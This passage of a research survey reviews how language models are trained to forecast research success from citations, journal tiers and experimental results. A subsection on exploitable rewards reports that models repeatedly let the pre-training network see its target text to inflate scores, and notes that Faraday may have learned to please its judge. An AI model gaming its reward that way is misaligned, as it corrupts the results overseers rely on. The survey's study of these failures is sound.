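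## Models trained to predict which research succeeds

The models in TasteVal's prediction test had no training in forecasting research results. Such training takes many examples of research with known outcomes, and the published literature contains millions. Several groups have trained models on this literature, using citation counts, benchmark scores or journals' decisions as the outcome. The models learn from work that other people finished, so they never have to run experiments.

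### Scientific Judge

Tong and colleagues, who define taste through expected citations, trained a model called Scientific Judge to pick the more cited of two papers. They formed 720,341 pairs from 2.1 million papers posted on the arXiv preprint server up to 2024. Both papers in a pair came from the same narrow field and about the same time, so neither would have more citations just because it was older or in a busier field. The more cited paper had to lead by at least eight citations and by at least 30% of its own count. A pair with 100 and 80 citations doesn't qualify, for example, because the lead is only 20% of 100. Physics supplied 83% of the pairs.

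The model reads both titles, abstracts and publication dates, writes out its reasoning and answers A or B. A correct answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0. During training the model answers each question eight times, and the algorithm compares each reward $r_i$ with the others in its group:

$$\hat{A}_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}.$$

If six of the eight answers are correct, the mean is 0.75 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each correct answer then gets +0.58 and each wrong one gets −1.73, and training makes the correct answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely. The model learns only from pairs on which its eight answers differ, and it receives no explanation of what makes a paper influential.

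#### Why a score below 50% can beat guessing

Tong and colleagues show the model each test pair once in each order and count the pair as correct only if the model picks the right paper both times. A model that always picks the first paper scores 0%, and one that picks at random scores 25%. The smallest base model scored 5.3%, almost certainly because it chose by position. Training raised its score to 61.9%, and much of that rise must come from learning to ignore the order.

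The rule also makes the gains of better models harder to interpret. If a model gets a share $s$ of pairs right in both orders, its ordinary accuracy is between $s$ and $(1+s)/2$, depending on how many of its failures were contradictions. The base version of the 30-billion-parameter model (the 30B model) scored 69.7%, so its ordinary accuracy was between 69.7% and 84.9%. After training it scored 82.7%, so its ordinary accuracy was between 82.7% and 91.4%. Some of the 13-point gain may therefore come from more consistent answers rather than better-informed ones.

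#### Results

The table shows the 30B model's scores before and after training, in per cent.

| Test | Pairs | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main test | 1,000 | 69.7 | 82.7 |
| Papers from 2025 | 904 | 71.7 | 83.1 |
| Papers from September to December 2025 | 194 | 69.6 | 81.4 |
| Main test, after training on computer science only | 1,000 | 69.7 | 76.4 |
| Conference review scores | 611 | 76.8 | 88.5 |
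| Online attention | 599 | 78.1 | 86.3 |
| Biology preprints | 160 | 65.0 | 70.6 |

OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Thinking, a much larger model without this training, scored 81.6% on the main test. That is about level with Scientific Judge, since a difference of 1.1 points on 1,000 pairs could easily be chance. GPT-5.4 did better in computer science (87.5% against 83.5%), and Scientific Judge did better in mathematics and in physics, which made up most of its training data. An earlier version of the work, which Tong and colleagues summarise on their project page, used 696,758 pairs and reported a rise from 66.3% to 80.6%.

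In the main test, the winning paper has at least twice as many citations as the other, and at least 32 more. Most decisions about research are harder, because a laboratory head choosing between two sensible projects rarely faces so wide a gap.

The late 2025 papers are the best test of whether the model is relying on memory. The base model came out at the end of July 2025, so its training data can't include papers from September onwards, and its gain on them was as large as on the rest. However, Tong and colleagues counted the citations in July 2026, when the 2025 papers were about seven to nineteen months old. The test therefore measures early attention, while they define taste in terms of total citations over all future years.

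Transfer between fields was partial. Training on computer science alone raised the score by 3.4 points in mathematics and 6.5 in physics, compared with 9.8 and 16.8 when training covered all fields. Roughly a third of what the model learned about judging papers in these subjects therefore seems to carry over from computer science. The gain in biology was nine pairs out of 160. The earlier version reported a much larger gain, from 45.0% to 71.2%, mainly because the base model scored much lower there.

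### Scientific Thinker

Tong and colleagues then used a 4B version of Scientific Judge to train a second model, Scientific Thinker, to propose ideas. Given the title and abstract of a highly cited 2025 paper, it writes a title and abstract for a follow-up. One of these papers was about whether reinforcement learning can give a language model abilities its base model lacks. Scientific Thinker proposed a bonus for attempts that differ from what the base model usually does but still look promising.

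Nobody knows the outcome of an idea that nobody has tried, so the ideas have to compete with each other. The model writes $G$ ideas for the same paper, and Scientific Judge compares every pair of them. The reward for idea $i$ is

$$r_i=\frac{1}{G-1}\times(\text{number of rival ideas it beats}).$$

Suppose the first of four ideas beats the other three, the second beats two, the third beats one, and the fourth beats none. Their rewards are 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0. In the experiment, $G$ was 8, which takes 28 comparisons.

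The average score is always 1/2, even if all the ideas are poor, just as the average of the co-scientist's Elo ratings never changes. But this tournament changes the model's weights, so Scientific Thinker can write better ideas for the next paper without another tournament.

Tong and colleagues compared the model before and after training by having each version propose one idea for the same paper. Three language models, GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, voted on which idea would get more citations. A 50% win rate for the trained version would mean no improvement.

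| Model and source of reward | Win rate, papers from January to July 2025 (%) | Win rate, papers from August to December 2025 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 30B, rewarded by Scientific Judge | 81.5 | 83.0 |
| 30B, rewarded by the Judge's untrained base model | 73.0 | 70.5 |
| 4B, rewarded by Scientific Judge | 76.5 | 76.0 |

Most of the 30B model's improvement came from training against a language model's judgments of ideas, and citation training added a smaller share. As the middle row shows, a reward model that had never trained on citations produced 23 of the 31.5 points by which the 30B model exceeded 50% on the earlier papers, and 20.5 of 33 on the later ones. Against ideas from the three voting models, Scientific Thinker won 54.2% of the time on average, up from 30.3% before training. It beat GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 but lost to Gemini 3 Pro.

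#### Language models as the only judges

Tong and colleagues acknowledge that nobody carried out any of these ideas. They defend the evaluation by reporting that the same three-model vote picks the more cited of two published papers 84.4% of the time. But published abstracts describe work that succeeded. Scientific Thinker writes abstracts for work nobody has done, and it may have learned to describe the results a successful paper would report. When Si and colleagues had experts carry out both machine and human ideas, ratings of the machine ideas fell more.

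*HindSight* (Jiang, 2026) gives a reason to distrust LLM judges of research ideas. A language model proposed 200 ideas in AI from literature published before June 2023, half of them with the help of a literature search. Jiang then looked for close matches among 27,589 papers from the next 30 months. An idea's score was the impact of its best match, weighted 60% for citations and 40% for publication at a leading conference, or zero if nothing matched. Ideas written with a literature search scored 2.5 times as high as the others, yet an LLM judge rated the two groups almost equally, at 7.44 and 7.40 out of 10. Among the ideas written with a search, those the judge rated higher for novelty or expected impact tended to score lower. The judge gave 8 out of 10 to a vague proposal for a game-theoretic framework that matched no later paper.

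Matching penalises unusual ideas, as the comparison of proposals with 2026 papers showed, so some of the negative relation with novelty comes from the scoring method. The negative relation with expected impact is harder to explain this way, because citations are a large part of the score. *HindSight* used a single, fairly small judge that lacked Scientific Judge's training. Still, a system that optimises against such judges could easily learn to sound ambitious. In a small blind study of 26 pairs in *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), a judge that read only the text often couldn't tell an idea that researchers had executed from an untested one.

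### Learning from results and publication decisions

Scientific Judge's input also includes information that nobody has when choosing a project, because abstracts usually report what the researchers found. A physicist who reads that a material conducts electricity without resistance at room temperature can predict from that result alone that the paper will be widely cited.

Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, tested whether a model could predict which of two methods had done better on most benchmarks. They took the methods from conference papers that compared several methods for the same purpose, such as getting a chatbot to ignore its safety training, and described each one without its results. Each pair had results on at least three benchmarks, all from the same paper, which reduces differences in how researchers ran the tests.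 The test contained 1,585 pairs, each with at least one method published after GPT-4.1's training data ended.

Wen and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on the correct answers for 6,000 older pairs and gave it a tool for searching earlier papers. Its accuracy rose from 51.9% to 77.0%. They describe the untrained models as no better than random guessing, but they also required a model to give the same answer when the order of the pair was reversed, so 51.9% may reflect some skill. The older GPT-3.5 improved only from 45.0% to 53.7% with the same data. If a simple verbal cue gave away the winner, the weaker model would probably have learned it too.

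#### The comparison with experts

Twenty-five natural language processing researchers judged 45 of the pairs, with five researchers per pair, and spent about nine minutes on each. Their majority verdict was right on 22 pairs (48.9%), and the trained system was right on 29 (64.4%). Counting only the best researcher on each topic raises the human score to 27, but the best can be identified only after seeing the answers. With 45 pairs, the system's true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 50% to 77%. The result is decent evidence that the system is at least as good as a typical expert giving a quick opinion, but weak evidence that it is much better. An expert with a day to read the literature might score higher.

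#### Tests for superficial cues

In a paper that proposes a new method, the new method usually wins, so a model could do well by picking whichever description sounded newer. Wen and colleagues split the test pairs by whether the newer method had won, and the system's accuracy was about the same in both groups. Adding the name of a famous laboratory to the losing idea also had little effect on its predictions, though it slightly favored longer descriptions.

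They then had a language model suggest hundreds of other possible shortcuts, such as a preference for mathematical complexity, and kept 289 that they could test. The system's accuracy averaged 81.3% when the shortcut pointed to the right answer and 68.5% when it pointed to the wrong one. The system evidently makes some use of these features or of something correlated with them, but it keeps most of its accuracy when they point to the wrong answer.

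Unpublished work gives the cleanest test, but the evidence from it is thin. Wen's group tested their system on 33 comparisons between a new idea and its baseline, taken from the study in which experts had carried out human and machine ideas. The system got 21 right (63.6%). Random guessing would do at least that well about 8% of the time. It would also help to know how often the new idea won, because always picking the baseline, or always picking the new idea, might have scored as well.

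*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan, 2026) repeated the approach with 11,488 pairs from public leaderboards. Its 8-billion-parameter model reached 77.1%, compared with 61.1% for GPT-5. The main test used ideas that were not part of this training, but they came from the same leaderboards and years, so the model may have learned which techniques did well in a period it had already seen. The paper also reports some transfer to newer work outside language processing.

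#### Journal decisions

Gong, Li and Zhou (2026), in *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, object to citations as a measure of success because citations build up over years and depend on the journal's prestige and the authors' networks. They instead sorted articles into four tiers by the standing of the journal that published them. Their models predicted an article's tier from only its research question and theoretical framing, without seeing methods, results or names. All test articles appeared after June 2025.

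Guessing would score 25%. The best trained model for each of eight social sciences scored between 55.0% (public administration) and 85.5% (psychology), with 59.2% in management. Eleven leading untrained models averaged 31.1%, and the majority vote of 48 journal editors and board members scored 41.6% on the articles where it produced a winner.

Despite these gaps, the untrained models did well when Gong and colleagues gave them a simpler task. Asked which of two management pitches was better, GPT-4.1 was right 76.0% of the time before training and 84.3% after. The untrained models could often rank two ideas, but they rated weak ones too highly, and six of the eleven never put an article in the lowest tier. Much of the gain in the four-tier test may therefore come from learning where a field draws the boundaries between tiers.

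A journal's tier also reflects more than the quality of its articles. Journals specialise, so a model that learned which journals publish which topics would predict tier well without judging any idea. Gong and colleagues argue that if such surface cues were enough, untrained models would have used them too. This isn't convincing, because a model may need training to learn which topics go with which tier.

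#### Answers with and without reasoning

In these experiments, models learned better from bare answers than from reasoning. Wen and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 scored 48% when trained on its own explanations and 77% when trained on answers alone. In management, reinforcement learning with written reasoning reached 40.3%, against 55% to 59% for direct training, and Mule and colleagues' model lost about six points when they made it explain itself. This resembles a chemist who recognises a promising project but can't state the rule. But Wen's explanations came from a model that was bad at the task, so they may have been poor explanations. Scientific Judge improved with written reasoning, though nobody has reported a version trained without it.

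### Judges that fail

Models without such training often do badly at related tasks, even when they do well on citation pairs. In one small test, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 ranked 38 papers on reinforcement learning for language models from a short statement of each paper's core idea, but none could predict how quickly the papers gathered citations in their first 15 months. When Gemini read the full introductions and methods, its ranking correlated with the real one at 0.525, but those sections often discuss results.

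The contrast with GPT-5.4's 81.6% on Scientific Judge's test is smaller than it looks. All 38 papers had at least 20 citations and covered nearly the same topic, so the set had no obvious failures. The models also saw much less text than in Scientific Judge's test. The two results suggest that models not trained for this task can tell a successful paper from an unsuccessful one when they read a finished abstract, but have trouble ranking reasonable ideas.

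Judging whether a study is sound is a separate problem from predicting whether it will succeed. In *SoundnessBench*, Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) removed the results from 1,099 submissions to the ICLR conference and asked 12 models, none trained for this task, whether the planned experiments could test the hypothesis. The researchers used reviewers' soundness scores to label the proposals sound or unsound. On average, the models approved 92% of the sound proposals and 74% of the unsound ones. When told to reject anything not clearly strong, they approved 36% of the sound proposals and 20% of the unsound ones.

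An approval therefore multiplied the odds that a proposal was sound by about 1.2 with the normal prompt and 1.8 with the strict one. GPT-5.4 did best with the normal prompt, at about 2.1, but approved 35% of the unsound proposals. A model can evidently predict citations well and still miss a faulty experiment. The reviewers had seen the finished papers, which may have revealed flaws that weren't visible in the proposals. But when 12 researchers judged 327 of the proposals without seeing the results, the models still approved 65% of those the researchers called unsound.

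Putting examples in the prompt does not adequately replace training, at least on the AI safety proposals that Baig and colleagues collected. When they showed models a selection of researchers' past preferences, only some models improved. The models' explanations often relied on crude rules, such as which techniques a particular researcher seemed to like.

### Merit, fashion and prominence

One of Tong and colleagues' examples shows how hard it is to tell whether citations reflect merit, fashion or the authors' fame. Scientific Judge correctly picked a July 2025 paper on a new reinforcement learning algorithm over one on generating training data. Its stated reason was that algorithms stay useful for longer. But reinforcement learning for language models was also one of the most popular topics that year, and several of the algorithm paper's authors had helped build the widely used Qwen models.

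#### What the controls remove

Matching papers by field and date removes the most obvious differences between them, and Tong and colleagues added two further controls. The first test used 541 pairs in which both papers came from the same computer science professor, subfield and calendar quarter. The second used 245 pairs on closely related topics, matched by a numerical measure of how similar their abstracts are. On both tests, training still improved the 4B and 30B models by 8.3 to 11.8 points. The 30B model's gains were roughly two thirds or more of its gain on the main test.

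Fame and topic are therefore unlikely to explain the whole improvement, but these controls may not fully remove their effects. A professor may write one paper with a student and another with a famous company. Two papers can be similar overall even if only one uses a currently popular method. None of the controls separates ideas that deserved attention from ideas that were just easy to build on.

The remaining result is a gain of about ten points in predicting which of two similar papers other researchers will cite more. The model learned this from outcomes, and the gain holds for papers published after the base model's release. This is learned idea judgement only in a limited sense, because the model's input usually includes the work's results and the test leaves out pairs with similar citation counts. Experiments by Wen's and Gong's groups show that models can also learn when the results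 are hidden, though from other outcome signals.

#### Whether other signals agree

Scientific Judge's success on review scores does not settle the matter in favour of merit, even though reviewers read the whole paper, because each test pair set a paper from the top tenth of ratings against one from the bottom tenth. *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (2026) found a correlation of 0.57 between human review scores and citations among 126 papers. It also cites earlier work in which the correlation was 0.17 among papers accepted as posters and 0.22 among rejected or withdrawn ones. Most of the agreement between reviewers and later readers may therefore come from the difference between accepted and rejected papers, and acceptance itself brings readers. Language models' scores correlated less strongly with citations than human reviewers'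 scores did, at 0.24 to 0.38.

Patent citations are a measure of success that depends less on academic fashion. In *Can Large Language Models Estimate the Likely Technological Impact of Scientific Research? (2026)*, one LLM score identified 89% of the biotechnology papers in the top third for patent citations. The scores also gave high ranks to many papers that patents hardly cited. The scores could help with a first screening, but not with a decision about a single project.

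Standards also change. When Gong and colleagues trained a model on management articles from 2015 to 2020, it scored 46.7% on the 2025 test, while the same model trained on recent data scored 58.3%. The older-data model labeled about 50% too many articles exceptional, probably because the top journals have become more selective. Some of what these models learn is evidently the taste of a particular period, so they will need retraining as that taste changes.

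Retraining a judge on citations may become less useful if language models choose more of those citations. *Citing Less Critically* (2026) reports that models citing work from a series of computer science conferences disproportionately cited papers that were already popular. If researchers accept such suggestions, future citation counts will partly reflect the biases of earlier models, and a judge trained on those counts would learn these biases as if they were the research community's preferences.

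#### One standard or many

Advice based on the research community's verdict would be the same for every researcher, even if the record of that verdict were perfect. In *Learning Individual Scientific Taste with Privileged Hindsight Distillation*, Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026) had seven researchers in quantum algorithms choose between pairs of proposals. Two of them made opposite choices on the same pairs, so no single ranking could match both. The system started from a shared model of taste, adjusted it to each person after 15 choices, and then predicted ten more.

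Personalizing the shared model helped surprisingly little, raising its score from 68.0% to 69.3% on a measure that gives more weight to confident choices. The choice of starting model mattered more. The personal version scored 64.4% when it started from Scientific Judge and 58.3% when it started from a general-purpose judge. With only 70 test choices, none of these differences is secure, but they suggest that citation training had captured some of what these seven researchers value in common.

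## Models trained on the results of their own ideas

Several groups have trained models on the results of the models' own ideas, rather than on other people's papers, as Scientific Judge was. A model proposes an idea, a computer tests it, and the result changes the model's weights. This is the most direct test of whether a model can learn taste from outcomes. Nearly all this work is in computing, where a test can finish within an hour.

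### Testing ideas automatically

Training on results takes thousands of tests, far too many for experts to carry out by hand as they did in Si's earlier experiment. Si, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, therefore built an automatic executor with three parts:

- The Implementer has a language model write ten versions of the code changes an idea needs. The model gets up to two chances to repair a version that doesn't fit the existing program, and the Implementer passes on the first version that fits.
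- The Scheduler finds free GPUs.
- The Worker runs the experiment and returns the score.

The models worked on two problems. In the pre-training problem, the goal is to help a small language model learn faster from raw text. The reward is 1 divided by the small model's loss after 25 minutes of training, where loss measures how badly it predicts new text. In the post-training problem, the goal is to improve GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that compares each answer's reward with those of the other answers in its group. The reward is the share of mathematics problems that a small model solves after training with the modified method. People chose both problems, wrote the starting code and set the rewards, so the experiment tests whether a model learns to propose better ideas, but not whether it can select problems.

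### Search and reinforcement learning

Si and colleagues first searched without changing the models' weights, much as AlphaEvolve does. Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 each proposed 50 or 80 ideas per round for ten rounds. Some ideas had to combine the strengths of earlier successes, and the others had to be new.

The best post-training idea raised accuracy from 48.0% to 69.4%, about the same as the 68.8% achieved by the best student in a Stanford course that set the same problem. The best pre-training idea cut the time needed to reach a target loss from 35.9 minutes to 19.7, but human competitors had already cut it to 2.1 minutes. Only Opus 4.5 kept improving over the rounds, while the other two models levelled off early. On pre-training, GPT-5 did clearly better when it could see earlier results than when it produced the same number of ideas independently, so it made some use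 of the feedback.

The researchers then trained Qwen3-30B, a smaller open model, on the results of its own ideas. Its average reward rose from 0.253 to 0.343 over 40 rounds on the post-training problem, and from 0.194 to 0.246 over 68 rounds on the pre-training problem. The best idea in each round did not get better on either problem.

Even the gain in the average may not come from better ideas. An idea whose code failed to run scored 0, and the unmodified post-training code scored 0.480. If every idea that ran had only matched that score, an increase in the share of ideas that ran from 53% to 71% would account for the whole rise in the average from 0.253 to 0.343. The model's reasoning also became much shorter during training, and ideas that followed long reasoning had failed to run more often, probably because they were more complicated.

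The ideas also became much less varied. At the start, 51 of the 128 pre-training ideas in a round were versions of two simple changes: swapping one standard way of rescaling the network's signals for another, and averaging the weights from several points in training. By the end, 119 were. The experiment shows that a model can earn more reward from real experiments without having better ideas. Because the searches used stronger models, the comparison doesn't establish that search is better than reinforcement learning in general.

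### Why rewarding the average favours safe ideas

Suppose the starting code scores 0.48 and a model can propose two kinds of idea. A safe idea always scores 0.50. A bold idea scores 0.70 one time in 20 and 0.40 the rest of the time, so its average is

$$0.05\times 0.70+0.95\times 0.40=0.415.$$

Training on the average reward moves the model towards safe ideas. But the best of 128 safe ideas can never score above 0.50, while a round of 128 bold ones has a 99.9% chance of including at least one that scores 0.70. A researcher who can afford many tests should prefer the bold ideas, since one great success is worth more than a good average. The safe idea is usually the sensible choice when there is only enough money for one test.

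Si and colleagues tried showing the model earlier results, rewarding it for longer outputs, and penalising ideas that shared many words with those of the previous round. None of these remedies clearly helped, though the researchers stopped these runs early.

A penalty on shared words may miss a loss of variety in methods. In *REI*, Zou, Feng and colleagues (2026) trained a model to suggest improvements to software such as recommender systems. It learned first from the history of changes to the code, then from a second model that predicted whether each new suggestion would work. During the second stage, measures of variety in wording changed by 2% to 8%, while measures of variety in method changed by 18% to 29%. The model was describing the same few methods in different words. Its rewards rose on the task it trained on but not on other tasks.

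More accurate feedback made the problem worse. The most common family of methods made up 49.1% of suggestions when the predictor ranked 55% of pairs correctly, 58.8% when it ranked 67% correctly, and 62.5% when it ranked 83% correctly. A more accurate predictor presumably ranks the currently best family higher more consistently, so training pushes the model towards that family faster.

To counter this, Zou and colleagues lowered the rewards for suggestions from families that usually score well, but exempted the best suggestion from each family. In tests on a company's recommender system, the model's first suggestion worked 69% of the time with this correction and 68% without it. At least one of three suggestions worked 83% of the time with it and 79% without it, so the correction helped mainly when the model could make several attempts. Human experts' first suggestions worked 32% of the time,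 so most of the model's lead over them evidently came from other parts of the training, which included the record of what earlier engineers had tried.

### Changing the weights during a search

Some systems accept that the model will become narrow and train it on a single problem. In TTT-Discover, which Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026) describe in *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, the model's weights change while it searches, and only the best solution matters. For attempts that start from the same earlier solution, training maximises

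$$J_\beta=\log \mathbb{E}\left[e^{\beta R}\right],$$

where $R$ is the reward and $\beta$ controls how much the highest rewards count. When $\beta$ is close to 0, this is nearly the same as maximising the average. In the example above, with $\beta=20$, the average of $e^{\beta R}$ is about 2.9 times as high for bold ideas as for safe ones, so training would favour the bold ones. The system adjusts $\beta$ as it goes, because a high value makes early training unstable and a low one leaves too little to learn from later. It chooses earlier solutions to build on by the best result each has led to, with a bonus for those it has rarely tried.

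Yuksekgonul and colleagues' method, TTT-Discover, trains a model on its own attempts at a problem. They gave OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b 25,600 attempts per problem, at a cost of about $500. On a problem of Erdős about how evenly two sets of numbers can overlap, TTT-Discover lowered the best known bound from AlphaEvolve's 0.380924 to 0.380876. The same model also beat AlphaEvolve with fixed weights and as many independent attempts, reaching 0.380906. On another problem, TTT-Discover fell slightly short of AlphaEvolve's record.

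The most informative test varied the training and the starting points separately. The task was to write a fast GPU program for a calculation used in predicting protein structures. The table gives the best program's running time in microseconds. The best human entry took 1,371 microseconds.

| Training | Every attempt from scratch | Attempts build on earlier solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Weights fixed | 5,352 | 2,061 |
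| Trained on the average reward | 5,329 | 1,986 |
| Trained to favour the highest rewards | 5,274 | 1,203 |

Training on the average reward hardly helped. Training that favoured the highest rewards cut the time by about 40%, but only when the model could build on earlier solutions. These results appear to come from single runs on one task, and more tuning might have improved the weaker versions.

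Training on the average works in some conditions. *ThetaEvolve* (Wang, Su and colleagues, 2025) combined ordinary GRPO with a search like AlphaEvolve's and penalised the model for repeating programs already in the database. One task was to pack 26 circles into a square with the largest possible sum of radii. A 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 2.35 with training and 2.10 without, even though the untrained model had three times as many rounds. A stronger 8-billion-parameter model came close to the record either way, so training could add little. When every attempt had to start from the same initial program, training did worse than plain search.

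#### Training only the model that chooses

Jiang, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving in Thought Space*, extended TTT-Discover by separating strategy from coding, as TasteVal does. A small model proposes changes to the current solution and learns from the score. GLM-5.2, a much stronger model whose weights stay fixed, writes the code.

This system scored 91.89 at packing irregular shapes into a board, compared with 89.10 for the best human solution. Two search systems that used GLM-5.2 without training scored 83.80 and 78.36, so the strong coding model alone doesn't explain the result, although the search methods and budgets also differed. Since the small model never writes the final code, its training affects only decisions about what to try. That comes closer to training experimental taste than TTT-Discover does, but the problem and the scoring method are still fixed.

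#### Learning without new weights

A system can also learn from its results by taking notes. *Can Test-Time Memory Evolution Outperform Test-Time Training for Scientific Discovery?* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) replaces the weight updates in TTT-Discover and ThetaEvolve with a written memory. The model records practical lessons and ideas that raised the score, then picks from these when it tries to improve a solution. The memory version beat the training version's published results on all five mathematical tasks and used about 83% to 85% less computation. On the Erdős problem it reached 0.380862.

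The margins were small, and the researchers compared their own runs with figures from the original papers, but the result is still good evidence that a capable model can use experience within one problem without changing its weights. Updating the weights would be more valuable if it also helped the model with later problems.

### What carries over to other problems

TTT-Discover isn't meant to apply what it learns on one problem to others. Wang and colleagues did test for this kind of transfer, using the small model they had trained on circle packing, with its weights fixed, on other mathematical problems. Its average results were clearly better than the untrained model's and often matched those of models trained on the new problems. Its best results improved only slightly. In a separate check, rewarding the model only for producing edits in the right format gave no improvement, so the trained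 model had learned more than the format. However, it may have learned to write better optimisation code in general rather than to judge which approach suits a problem.

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) tried to teach this ability directly in *Evolution Fine-Tuning*. They had a large model search for solutions to 371 optimisation problems, then trained much smaller models on about 156,000 recorded steps. On 22 problems outside the training set, the small models beat their untrained versions by 10.22% on average. Some of this gain must come from imitating a larger model, but the outcomes of the recorded steps also mattered, at least in a test on three problems. A model trained only on steps that had raised the score beat the untrained model on all three, while one also trained on unsuccessful steps did worse than the untrained model.

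In *Scaling Automatic Research Agents via World Models* (2026), Yang, Sarwar and colleagues give stronger evidence that a model can learn from its own results. They trained agents on past machine learning competitions, using each agent's score as the reward, and tested them on unseen competitions. A 9-billion-parameter agent's average entry beat 9.6% of the human entries before training and 18.8% after. The score doesn't show how much of the gain came from choosing better approaches and how much from writing code that worked.

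### Faraday

All of these systems rely on a numerical score. In *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research*, Falck, Sabri and colleagues (2026) used a different reward to train Faraday, an agent that repeats published experiments. They took 310 figures from 100 papers on machine learning and its scientific uses. For each figure, the agent gets the paper with that figure removed and has one hour on a seventh of a GPU. This is usually too little to repeat the original experiment, so the agent has to decide which smaller experiment would still test the paper's claim.

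Faraday is a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model that can hand the coding to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, which runs on the much larger GPT-5.5. An LLM judge inspects the code, the resulting figure and the record of the agent's work, and can rerun the code. It scores five things: resemblance to the original figure, support for the claim, whether the experiment tests what the paper describes, use of the computing budget, and honesty. The reward is the average of these scores over three separate judgements.

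#### The gain over the base model

With the same tools, the base model was the weakest agent in the comparison, but it became the strongest after training on 242 of the tasks. It then outscored both Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on 73% of the training tasks and 60% of the 68 test tasks. The second figure is fairer because the model had not trained on those tasks, which also came from different fields, such as chemistry and materials science. Rewriting the instructions for GPT-5.5 over 24 rounds did not bring it level with the trained model.

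Some of Faraday's choices look like good experimental taste. In one task, it had to train a network to produce a regular rhythm. When the first attempt failed, Codex began to set the network's weights by hand, which would have produced the right figure without showing that the network could learn the rhythm. Faraday stopped Codex and found a way to train the network. In another task, Faraday ran each experiment five times and reported the variation, while the best run by GPT-5.5 did each one once. But the researchers picked these examples from the tasks where Faraday had its largest leads.

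The main weakness is that the same judge supplied the reward and the final scores, so Faraday may partly have learned to produce work that this judge scores highly. On a set of tasks where two versions of the judge disagreed strongly, the judge ordered about 60% of pairs the same way as human experts, who agreed with each other on about 65%. In a second study, experts preferred Faraday's work to both rivals' work in 29 of 41 cases, but the judge had given Faraday a clear lead in all 41, and nobody has shown that people prefer its work on average.

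#### Choosing new experiments

To see whether Faraday could do more than replicate, Falck and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 write 20 variations on the published experiments. Half tested the original claim on a new dataset or in a new setting, and half tested a new claim. The judge preferred Faraday's work to GPT-5.5's on 19 of the 20, though nobody has checked whether people agree with the judge on such tasks.

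This is a promising sign that the training transfers to designing experiments no paper describes. But Claude supplied the claims, so the result doesn't show whether Faraday would choose one worth testing.

### Obstacles to training on outcomes

#### Slow and costly feedback

Each round of pre-training ideas in the experiment by Si and colleagues used 1,024 GPUs. At 25 minutes a round, 68 rounds take as much as 29,000 GPU-hours, even though the problem was chosen for its short experiments.

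Yang and colleagues reduced the computing time by having a language model predict how most entries would score. They actually ran about 10% of the tests and used those results to correct the predictions. For the 9-billion-parameter agent, training took 349 GPU-hours instead of 1,174, and its average entry then beat 21.6% of human entries instead of 18.8%. When the agent was trained on uncorrected predictions alone, its average entry beat 16.1%.

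The method works only to the extent that a model can predict a result by reading the code. When it can't, the correction gives more weight to the real tests, and the method saves much less. The experiments most worth running often have results that nobody can predict.

#### Rewards that a model can exploit

During early development, models repeatedly found ways to let the pre-training network see the text it was supposed to predict. Si and colleagues responded by locking the evaluation settings and making the network predict one token at a time. For post-training, they kept the scoring code where the executor couldn't change it. These measures close particular loopholes, but the ideas still lost variety because the model could earn more reward from dull ideas without exploiting a loophole.

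Faraday's judge is harder to exploit with a fixed strategy because it examines the whole process and the agent has no access to the marking scheme. The same judge rated Faraday about as honest as Claude Opus 4.8, so training had at least not made it visibly less honest than its strongest rival.

#### Credit for early decisions

A single final score doesn't show which decision caused it. A good idea can fail because of bad code. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 coded its own post-training ideas, 84% of them ran, but only 42% of the same ideas ran when GPT-5 coded them. A model trained on GPT-5's results would have learned to avoid many workable ideas.

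Faraday's judge therefore also estimates how much each step contributed to the result, and training changes the model most at the steps with the highest estimates. Falck and colleagues found that this helped keep training stable, although they cite another group that tried something similar without success. Jiang and colleagues avoid part of the difficulty by training only the model that chooses the strategy, but bad code can still lower that model's reward. In one comparison, training an 8-billion-parameter strategist gave about the same score as training the whole 120-billion-parameter system (83.19 against 83.72) and cost 58% less.

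#### No agreed reward for choosing problems

None of these experiments rewarded a model for choosing a good problem. Si and colleagues suggest adding novelty and interest to the reward, but they don't know how to measure either. In *Openhagen Worlds* (2026), a set of simulated laboratories for training agents, the reward covers the decision to keep, revise or reject a claim, or to say that the evidence is insufficient. But here too, someone else chooses the claim.

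The reward for Scientific Thinker's ideas came from a model trained on citations, which avoids the wait for results but passes on that model's errors. With real results, 68 rounds of training would take more than 15 months, even if 128 projects could run in parallel and each could be judged after only a week.
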